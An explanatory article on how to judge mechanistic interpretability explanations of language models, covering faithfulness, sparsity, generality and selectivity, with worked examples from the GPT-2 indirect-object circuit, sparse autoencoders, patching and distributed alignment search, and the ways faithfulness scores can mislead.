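# Faithfulness, sparsity, generality and selectivity: how to judge interpretability explanations of neural networks

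## What is being judged, and by which four criteria?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internals. It produces explanations, which are claims that certain parts of a network, working in a stated way, produce a stated behaviour. Two explanations of the same behaviour in the same model can differ considerably, and the field has no settled way to tell which is better. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, complain that most studies devise their own ad hoc evaluations. They propose four criteria instead: a good explanation is faithful to the model, involves little of it, covers many inputs, and explains only the behaviour in question.

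### An example task and the parts of a network

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced it as a test case for GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task because the right answer is a single word and the prompts are easy to vary.

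A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The usual measure of behaviour on IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this kind. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Other set-ups give lower figures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92% when the model had to produce the answer itself, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

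GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and the MLP block transforms the information at a single position. Both add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers read from. Activations are the numbers the network computes during a run, and a neuron is one entry in a vector of activations. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, a head or an MLP block. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input.

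A circuit is a subset of the components and edges that, according to an explanation, carries out a task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline it works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and signal that this name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the prompt, a second group of heads picks up that signal and steers the attention of later heads away from "John".
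3. The later heads, which the paper calls name movers, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

This is an explanation in the full sense, since it names the parts, states how they work and states what they produce.

Heads and neurons have a drawback as units of explanation. Many of them are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The survey gives the example of a neuron that reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers alike. Much recent work therefore uses features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, that is, a weighted combination of neurons, that researchers take to stand for one concept. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols,

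x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

where x is the original activation vector, each v is a feature, each f(x) says how strongly that feature is present (for most features the value is zero), b is a constant vector and ε(x) is whatever the sum fails to capture. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, and the leftover ε still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. An explanation in terms of features is therefore an explanation of a slightly simplified copy of the model, unless it carries the leftover along as an extra part.

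### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its activation and watch the output. There are three common ways of doing this.

Ablation replaces the activation with a value that carries no task information. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on a non-zero average, so a sudden zero can disturb them in ways unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead used the mean of each head's output over prompts with three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave an apple to". This mean preserves what the prompts have in common, for example that a head is writing some name, but loses which name it is and the fact that one name occurred twice. Another option is to insert the value from one randomly chosen prompt.

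Patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For IOI, a researcher might run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John", and record the output of one head. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replaces that head's output with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's indirect effect. A large effect means the head carries information about which person is doing the giving.

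Steering aims to control a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations. The survey mentions work that amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. On the IOI prompt, a researcher could add a direction that favours "John" and see whether the answer flips. Side effects matter most for steering, because the same direction may also change the model's behaviour on quite different prompts.

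*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that one mathematical language covers all these techniques. In this language, an explanation is a simple causal model, judged by how well it matches the network, which is a complicated causal model.

### The four criteria

The survey sums up a good causal explanation as one that "explains the most general effects from the fewest non-trivial causes", then describes four properties such an explanation should have.

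Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the original model. If the IOI circuit is faithful, running it alone gives about the same preference for "Mary" as running all of GPT-2 small.

Sparsity means using as little of the network as possible. Papers on circuits often call it minimality. A circuit of 26 heads is sparser than one of 100, and a circuit that includes only particular edges between heads can be sparser still.

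Generality is the breadth of data that the explanation covers. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, and a circuit found on these may not describe how the model handles other text. They tried one variation, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, and they did not claim to fully understand what the heads were doing in such cases.

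Selectivity means explaining the phenomenon of interest and as little else as possible. If ablating a set of heads destroys the model's performance on IOI and also its ability to repeat a phone number from earlier in the text, those heads are not selective for IOI, however faithful the circuit is. For interventions, the equivalent is the off-target effect, an unintended change in behaviour. Few papers measure selectivity directly.

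The survey applies these criteria to mediators, its term for the kinds of unit (neurons, heads, features) used to write an explanation. It extends them to the explanations themselves, with somewhat different emphases depending on whether the goal is to explain a behaviour, test a hypothesis or edit a model.

On this account, the ideal is a Pareto optimum among the four criteria. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Say circuit A has 20 heads and reproduces 85% of the behaviour, while circuit B has 40 heads and reproduces 95%, and the two are equal in generality and selectivity. Neither is better on every criterion, so both can be optimal. A third circuit with the same generality and selectivity that needs 40 heads to reproduce 85% is not optimal, because A reproduces as much with fewer heads. The Pareto-optimal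 candidates together form the Pareto front.

Other lists of criteria are possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) starts from the philosophy of science and first requires an explanation to be falsifiable and to describe a causal mechanism. Among explanations that meet both requirements, it gives most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary". It also predicts a trade-off, in this case between accuracy and simplicity, and describes the best compromise as a point on a Pareto frontier.

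### Where the criteria came from

Two of the four criteria come from the IOI paper, which set out three tests for a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. F(C) is the average logit difference when the circuit C works normally and everything outside it is mean-ablated, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model.

Faithfulness is then the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

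They did not think faithfulness was enough, because of a result in their own experiments. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which had done little until then, took over. A circuit without these backup heads can look faithful and still be incomplete. Their idealised example is a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. An explanation that names only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism.

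The completeness test is designed to detect this. It removes a set K of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares what is left. The difference |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. In the parallel example, if K is the whole circuit that the explanation names, the explanation has nothing left while the model still uses the other circuit, so the gap is large. There are too many sets to try them all, so the researchers tested their circuit, the best known in the field, on a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But the hardest test, a greedy search for the worst case, showed that the circuit is incomplete, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

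Minimality, by contrast, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary parts. Removing one head at a time would understate the contribution of redundant heads, because a backup would mask the loss. A head v therefore passes if, for some set of heads K, removing v after K has been removed makes a clear difference. All 26 heads passed, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

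Which circuit looks better depends on the tests applied, as a comparison in the same paper shows. Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit, without the backup heads and a few others. By their description it has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and its faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit. The cruder circuit is therefore better on both faithfulness and size. Only the completeness test favored the full circuit, and even there the greedy search found similarly bad cases for both.

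*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) still gives these three tests as the way to evaluate a circuit. The 2026 survey keeps faithfulness and minimality, adds generality and selectivity, and has no separate entry for completeness. Without a completeness test, an explanation that leaves out the reserve components can still score well on the remaining criteria, as the 13-head circuit shows.

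### The faithfulness formula

A gap of 0.46 means little without knowing how large the full model's logit difference was. Most later work therefore uses a ratio, in the form that Marks and colleagues gave it:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m measures the behaviour, which for IOI is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting m(empty) removes the preference that remains when no component carries information about the particular prompt. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model.

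For the IOI circuit, the full model has m(G) = 3.56 and the circuit falls short by 0.46, so m(C) = 3.10. If the fully ablated model has no preference between the names, then m(empty) = 0 and f = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 0.87. If ablation instead left a preference of 1.0 for the right name, the same circuit would score (3.10 − 1.0) / (3.56 − 1.0) ≈ 0.82, because the preference that remains after full ablation is not credited to the circuit.

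The ratio can exceed 1. GPT-2 small contains heads that make the right name less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. With m(C) = 4.5, the formula gives 1.26. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a much higher score of 3.48. A score above 1 may be good for someone looking for the parts that help with a task, but as a description of the model it is an error, just as a score below 1 is.

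The *MIB* benchmark separates these two aims and also scores faithfulness and sparsity together. Each discovery method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots f against size. One score, the area under this curve, rewards methods that find helpful components early. The other, the area between the curve and the line f = 1, penalises any departure from the full model, upwards or downwards. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition between circuit-finding methods, also used the area under the faithfulness curve. These scores rank methods but do not determine which of the ten circuits to adopt as the explanation.

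### Why no criterion is enough alone

Each criterion has a perfect scorer that is worthless as an explanation.

An explanation that consists of the whole network is perfectly faithful, since setting C = G in the formula gives f = 1 on any task. It is also fully general, because it holds on every input the model can process. Yet it explains nothing. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network because we can read its weights and activation functions, but this knowledge does not bring understanding. The survey includes the word "non-trivial" in its definition to exclude this case.

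A full layer fails as an explanation in a less obvious way. Replacing all of one layer's activations with those from a run on another prompt makes the model produce the output for that other prompt, because everything the model computes has to pass through that layer. The layer is faithful, general and sparse if it counts as a single component, but the result shows only that the information went through it.

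The sparsest possible explanation is the empty circuit, which has faithfulness f = 0 by construction. A single neuron is nearly as sparse and usually not much more faithful. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They needed around 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, but fewer than 100 nodes in a circuit of SAE features to account for most of it. Some of those nodes were leftover terms ε, each of which is a whole vector and so not comparable to one neuron. Neurons are also often polysemantic, so a neuron that matters for one task may matter for many others, which makes it a sparse explanation but not a selective one.

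An intervention that does nothing scores perfectly on selectivity. For example, adding a steering vector of length zero changes no unrelated behaviour, but it doesn't change the answer to the IOI prompt either. A report of few off-target effects is therefore uninformative unless we also know how large the intended effect was.

An explanation can score high on both faithfulness and sparsity and be just as uninformative. For example, a component might raise the logit of "Mary" whatever the prompt. A circuit made of that component alone could reproduce the model's preference exactly on the running example, but it would give the wrong answer if the two names were swapped. Only a test on other prompts would reveal this flaw.

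### Human understandability

When the goal is to explain a behaviour to people, the survey adds a fifth criterion, human understandability, and calls it the hardest to quantify. Features from a well-trained SAE are typically easier to interpret than neurons, but the survey leaves open whether anyone can measure this reliably.

Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, and the features scored significantly higher. But these ratings cover one unit at a time, and a person may understand every unit in a circuit without being able to follow how dozens of them interact. The same paper shows that a circuit small enough to examine by hand can have low faithfulness. To study how Pythia-70M handles agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…"), the researchers raised the threshold for including a node until few enough were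 left to label. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, and the researchers could describe the algorithm it appears to implement.

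## When does a high faithfulness score mislead?

A faithfulness score of 0.21 shows that a circuit leaves most of a behaviour unexplained. A score near 1 is harder to interpret. It means that the circuit and the full model scored similarly on one test, which can happen even when the explanation is wrong.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A circuit can have a perfect average faithfulness score without matching the model on any prompt. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2 on each of two IOI prompts, and the fully ablated model has 0 on both. If a circuit gives 3.2 on one prompt and 0.8 on the other, its faithfulness scores are 1.6 and 0.4, which average to 1.0.

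The gap |F(M) − F(C)| that Wang and colleagues used has the same weakness, because both terms are averages over prompts. Here both are 2, so the gap is 0. Taking the absolute difference on each prompt and then averaging gives 1.2, which is 60% of the model's average logit difference. Another option is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the circuit and the model give to every possible next token. It is never negative, so an error on one prompt can't offset an error on another. But the average KL divergence can still be low when a circuit is right on most prompts and badly wrong on a few, so the worst cases are worth reporting too.

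*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) credits Miller and colleagues (2024) with showing that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs. It also cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on certain kinds of harmless input.

Averages can hide large effects in newer models as well. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models with three to four billion parameters label a sentence after seeing a few labelled examples. A prompt might pair complaints with the label "bar" and compliments with "foo", then end with a new complaint. They measured the margin in nats, as the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 2.7. Changing the order of the examples left the average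 margin unchanged, but it moved the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts. A test based on the average alone could miss a component that responds only to the order.

### What replaces the rest of the network

To run a circuit alone, researchers have to replace the rest of the network with something. Gao and Gao's experiments show how much the faithfulness score depends on the replacement they choose.

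Their explanation treats the prompt as a small memory. In Qwen3-4B, the model they examined most closely, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence (such as complaint or compliment) into the activations at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence, and copy those labels. Other heads turn the result into logits, and about two dozen "brakes" suppress whichever label came last. The mechanism also has a gate: if no label has appeared twice, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt, and no label is favored.

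The evidence for the individual parts is fairly good. Ablating twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on fresh prompts, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats.

For the faithfulness test, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and the late MLP blocks and replaced the output of every other head. They replaced outputs only at the last position, so the full network still built the memory at the label tokens. The test therefore covers how the model reads the memory but not how it writes it. They tried three kinds of replacement: each head's mean output over ordinary text, its mean output over prompts from the same task with the same pair of labels, and its output on a single other prompt of that kind (resampling). The table gives the margins in nats for ordinary-text means and for resampling, first with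 rare-word labels and then with symbol labels such as "foo". The resampling column is calculated from the changes that Gao and Gao report.

| What stays at the last position | Means over ordinary text | Resampling from matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.13 / 0.55 | 1.14 / 0.55 |
| Named heads | −0.79 / −0.88 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.83 / −0.79 | 0.16 / −0.10 |
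| No heads | −0.82 / −0.81 | 0.19 / −0.14 |

With ordinary-text means, the named heads lose the behaviour entirely. These margins give faithfulness scores of 0.02 and −0.05, compared with 0.51 and 0.59 under matched resampling. Gao and Gao describe the resampling result as keeping about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but the figures work out at 59% and 49%. The comparison is imperfect because the resampling set seems to include 12 heads that the authors added later, making 79 instead of 67.

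The paper attributes the collapse to the ordinary-text means, which lie 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than the task means do. Replacing the outputs of a thousand heads with these means pushes the activations away from any that the late layers received in training. The margin then falls to about the same level whichever heads remain, as the rows for random heads and no heads show, so the low score is not evidence against this circuit in particular.

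A matched replacement avoids that problem but makes the test easier to pass. The replacement preserves whatever the prompts have in common, as the means did in the IOI study, so the circuit can leave out heads that supply this shared information without lowering its score. A high score therefore supports the narrower claim that the circuit accounts for what distinguishes one prompt of this type from another.

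Mistakes in matching prompts can distort the score. The data set stored each prompt under two pairs of labels, and in their first version Gao and Gao took the replacement values from the next row. In the symbol test, that row was often the same prompt with the other pair of labels, so the values the circuit received from outside already reflected the right answer. The 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 nats, but with correct matching they fell 0.28 nats short of it. In a second data set, the next row had the same two labels swapped, so the same mistake lowered the circuit's score.

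Resampling and mean ablation also differ when both use matched prompts. A mean removes information about the answer, but a resampled prompt has the opposite answer about half the time, so it can add wrong information. With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", resampling gave margins 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower than the mean. Gao and Gao conclude that many heads outside the circuit carry some evidence about the answer when the label is a meaningful word.

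After further searches, they arrived at a set of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. Under resampling, this set's margin is more than double the full model's, exceeding it by 1.26 nats on rare-word labels and 0.89 on symbols. They call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, meaning that removing the other heads in those layers doesn't reduce the margin. But a circuit with twice the model's margin doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, probably because the heads left out include more that lower the margin.

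Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simpler task. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) sequences of the form "A B C D … A B C", where the right answer is "D". They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests each edge in the network and removes it if replacing its value changes the output by less than a set threshold. The replacement values came from prompts with random words in place of the second "A B C". With these values, the circuits in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With mean ablation their accuracy was 0.14 to 0.68, and with zero ablation the accuracy of the larger models' circuits fell to near chance. ACDC had chosen the edges using the corrupted prompts, so the circuits had an advantage when the test used the same kind of replacement.

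### Which connections the test keeps

A circuit's faithfulness score can also reflect edges that are not part of the circuit. In an edge-level test, researchers leave intact only the edges that the discovery method selected and replace what flows along the others. In a source-level test, they leave intact every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, including those the method did not select.

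The difference is large in a transformer because each component has edges to every component in later layers. In Pythia-1.4b, a head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 391 heads and MLP blocks in later layers and one to the output. If the circuit includes just one of these edges, a source-level test keeps all 392.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level testing raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points, though the typical gap was smaller. A gap that large could arise because even a sparse circuit can include an edge from every component. Their circuits for Pythia-1.4b kept about 2.8% of the network's 80,581 edges, or roughly 2,260, which is enough for five outgoing edges from each of the model's 408 heads and MLP blocks. If every component had even one selected edge, the source-level test would run the full network,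 which is faithful by construction.

Source-level testing can also make a discovery method look better than it is. Some methods score each edge separately with gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones, which may not connect into a working path. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested one such method, EAP-IG, at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, it recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99%. A source-level test would restore many of the missing connections and make the two methods look more alike.

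Most circuit studies reportedly test at the level of components or source nodes. This is reasonable if the explanation only claims that certain heads matter, but most explanations claim more. In the IOI explanation, for example, a signal travels through three groups of heads in turn. A test that keeps all 26 heads and every connection between them can't confirm that the signal takes this route, so the evidence for it has to come from other patching experiments.

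Gao and Gao ran experiments of this kind on their own circuit. They changed the class of one example sentence, which lowered the margin on rare-word labels by 1.80 nats. Patching the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original run reproduced 1.08 nats of this drop. They then repeated the patch with the inputs of the attention heads in the last six layers fixed at their original values, so that these heads could not respond to the patch. The effect fell to 0.81 nats, and to 0.39 nats when they also fixed the inputs of the late MLP blocks.

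About a quarter of what the readers write goes through the late heads that form the next step in the explanation. Around 40% goes through the MLP blocks, and the rest reaches the output directly. The readers do connect to the late heads, but most of their effect takes other routes, which running the explanation's heads together would not have revealed.

### Interventions trained to produce an effect

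The tests so far used replacement values from the network's own runs or averages over them. Some methods instead train part of the intervention, which introduces a different source of error.

The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search (DAS). It takes the part of the source prompt's activations that lies along one direction and copies it into a run on a base prompt. DAS learns the direction by adjusting it until the model gives the source prompt's answer. Researchers usually take a large change in the output as a sign that the direction carries the concept that distinguishes the two prompts.

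The obvious comparison is to replace the entire state at the same place, which requires no training. This often has no larger effect than replacing only part of the state, even though the whole contains the part. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) have Qwen2.5-0.5B complete a film review with "great" or "terrible". They patched the last state before the output, where replacing everything changes the answer exactly as much as changing the prompt would. Replacing only the part along the learned direction changed the answer three times as much.

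A two-dimensional example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the direction the output is sensitive to, so moving the state by v changes the output by w·v. Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1).

- Replacing the whole state moves it by (1, 0), and the output changes by 1.
- Now take a direction d of length 1 halfway between Δ and w, which is about (0.92, 0.38). Replacing only the part of the state along d moves it by (d·Δ)d, or about (0.85, 0.35). The output changes by 0.85 + 0.35 ≈ 1.21.
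- The rest of the change, about (0.15, −0.35), has an effect of −0.21.

The two effects add up to 1, the effect of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds in general, to first order, when a state is split into orthogonal parts. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposite effect on the output. In the example, the learned patch moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the states for the prompts do not differ. The patch's extra effect comes from this movement, which the network does not produce on these prompts.

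If w is (0, 1) instead, the output ignores the coordinate in which the prompts differ, so replacing the whole state does not change the output. Replacing only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 as an interpretability illusion. The learned direction combines a part of the state that does not affect the output with a part that does not vary with the input, which makes the network appear to use the information.

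The training objective explains why DAS ends up with such directions. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the source prompt's answer rises towards 1. Matching the effect of the whole state brings no special benefit, so training continues past that point, towards a direction between Δ and w. When all prompts share one direction w, the largest effect that any single direction can have, relative to the effect of the whole state, is

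½ · (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average change of the state. An angle of 45° gives the 1.21 of the example. Across tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

To check that the objective was responsible, they kept the method and the starting directions and changed only the loss. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, again patching the last state before the output. With cross-entropy, patching the DAS directions had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state. With a squared-error loss aimed at the effect of the whole state, the effect of the trained directions differed from that target by a median of 3%. Testing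 on new prompts does not reliably expose the problem, because the excess is not ordinary overfitting. On two-name IOI prompts built from unseen templates, DAS still had a larger effect than the whole state in all 13 cases.

The same comparison inside the network shows where DAS finds effects that the network does not produce. In six small models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, where a location is one part of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole prompt.

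The film review shows one way this happens. At the verb in layer 10, the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 of the full effect, while DAS moved it by 0.86. When the authors froze the attention patterns after that point, the effect of DAS also fell to 0.09. The learned direction had made later heads attend to the verb much more than they otherwise would. Averaging also hid differences between prompt pairs. In one training run, the direction had almost no effect (0.03) on half of the pairs, so nearly all of the average came from the other half.

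These results change how to read published rankings. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks seven methods on 29 linguistic tasks by how far their interventions move the output towards the counterfactual answer. DAS ranked first, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz later found that the benchmark's code had swapped the token positions of the two prompts, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored higher than replacing the whole state in all 90 entries, and the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Correcting the error raised several simpler methods to about the level of replacing the whole state, but DAS still scored highest on all 19 affected tasks.

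DAS's lead did not come from finding better locations. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and patched the whole state at the locations where DAS scored highest. The effect was about the same as at the best locations for whole-state patching. CausalGym also reports each method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching at seven of the nine model sizes, judging by the median task.

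Some published scores above 100% are uncertain. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b that scored 109.8% at a site where the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and got 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not score higher than the whole state.

An effect larger than that of the whole state does not prove that a direction is wrong, either. Makelov and colleagues tested a direction for IOI that they judged highly faithful to the model's computation, and it cut the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state. Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and argue that well-supported cases may reveal real causal structure that the network does not normally use. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction that the network does not use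 on ordinary prompts may help someone control the model, but it is a poor explanation of how the model reaches its usual answer.

Accuracy scores have a similar limitation. MIB scores most of its tasks for locating concepts by how often an intervention produces the expected answer. If interventions on a learned direction and on the whole state both get every answer right, accuracy cannot show that one has a much stronger effect on the output. The BlackboxNLP shared task counted a score above DAS as a gain, but without the whole-state comparison, nobody can tell whether the method located the concept better or only produced a larger excess.

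### Many explanations with the same score

Suppose a study avoids all of these problems. Its explanation may still be one of many that fit equally well.

A network could compute "exactly one of A and B is true" in at least two ways. It could compute "A or B" and exclude the case where both are true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. Both procedures give the right answer on all four possible inputs, so we cannot tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses. Intervening on the hidden neurons provides more evidence, and researchers hope that only one explanation will fit the results.

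Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this in networks small enough to check every candidate. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained the networks on Boolean functions like this one and followed two common strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute. The other is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Both strategies produced many valid explanations: several circuits with no error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

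An exhaustive search isn't feasible in a language model, but the copying experiments suggest that the problem persists there. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times, each time on a new sample of words of similar frequency. In Pythia-70m, two such circuits shared on average about 80% of the edges found in either, compared with only 39% in Pythia-1.4b. Yet every circuit in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on words of the frequency it was built from. Edges that ACDC selected for only one frequency range also raised accuracy almost as much on the other ranges. The researchers conclude that ACDC draws from a family of interchangeable circuits.

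When several circuits have equal scores, the network may really contain several routes to the same answer, like the parallel circuits that motivated the completeness test. Each circuit then describes part of what the network does, and it is a mistake to call one of them *the* circuit. Or there may be one mechanism that the tests are too coarse to identify. We can't tell which is the case from the equal scores alone.

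To check whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues (2025) show that this test becomes vacuous if the map can be any function.

A sufficiently flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations at some layer still contain all the information in the prompt, the map could recover the prompt, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and choose new activations that lead to the desired output. The algorithm would then pass the test whether or not the network used it. Much simpler maps can pose a similar danger, as CausalGym notes that DAS finds causal effects even in an untrained model.

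Restricting the map, for example to linear functions or to a single direction, leaves it far less room to carry out its own computation. But researchers have to justify the restriction, because a network might store a variable in a non-linear way that a linear map would miss. Nor is it enough on its own. The learned directions that beat the whole state were single directions, about as simple as a map can be. Sutter and colleagues also observed that a linear map can sometimes match the algorithm more often than the network gives the right answer, and suggested that the map may have learned the task.

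Stricter tests help with some of this. Researchers can compare the circuit and the model prompt by prompt, keep only the selected edges, and cut individual connections, as Gao and Gao did. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that an effect should count as evidence about the network only if replacing the whole state at the same place also produces it. Each check can rule out candidates that would pass on an average score, but more than one may remain. The candidates in the Boolean networks had already passed the tests in use without error.

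Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. In their framework, how well an algorithm approximates a network depends on three choices: how to measure the similarity between the two, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarise the results, for instance by the average or the worst case. This allows researchers to compare imperfect explanations, and almost all explanations are imperfect in practice. But a score such as 0.87 has no definite meaning until someone states these choices. In the two-prompt example, switching from the average to the worst case turns the perfect score into a poor one.

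However, degrees of faithfulness do not distinguish between candidates that score equally well. For those, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the discovery algorithm several times and keeping only the edges that most runs select. In their copying task, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The resulting subgraph is still one of many that would pass the test, but it depends less on chance variation in a single run.

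## Is a smaller explanation a better one?

When several circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, the obvious choice is the smallest, but which one is smallest depends on what we count, and researchers count different things.

### What can be counted

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Heads, neurons or MLP blocks in the circuit | Which connections between them matter |
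| Edges | Connections in the circuit | What each connection carries |
| L0 of an SAE | Features active on an average token | How many features are active across all tokens |
| Dictionary size | All the features an SAE can use | How few of them one behaviour needs |
| Non-zero weights | Weights that can affect the output | How many of them matter for a given task |
| Subspace rank | Independent directions in which an intervention can move the activations | Whether the network uses those directions |
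| Description length | Bits needed to write the explanation down | Whether a person can follow it |

An explanation can be small on one measure and very large on another. The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement with fewer than 100 nodes, but the features come from a far larger set. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of the model's six layers. Each SAE has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of entries in the model's 512-entry activation vectors, so the 18 SAEs have about 590,000 features in total. If each SAE has separate weights for detecting features and for writing them back, the SAEs contain about 600 million weights, more than eight times as many as the model itself.

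A reader of the circuit can ignore the features it doesn't use, but some of its nodes are error nodes (the leftover terms ε), and computing those takes the whole dictionary. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes from their circuits, the circuits performed badly however many features they included. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The circuits are therefore small partly because they rely on error nodes, which the explanation leaves unexplained.

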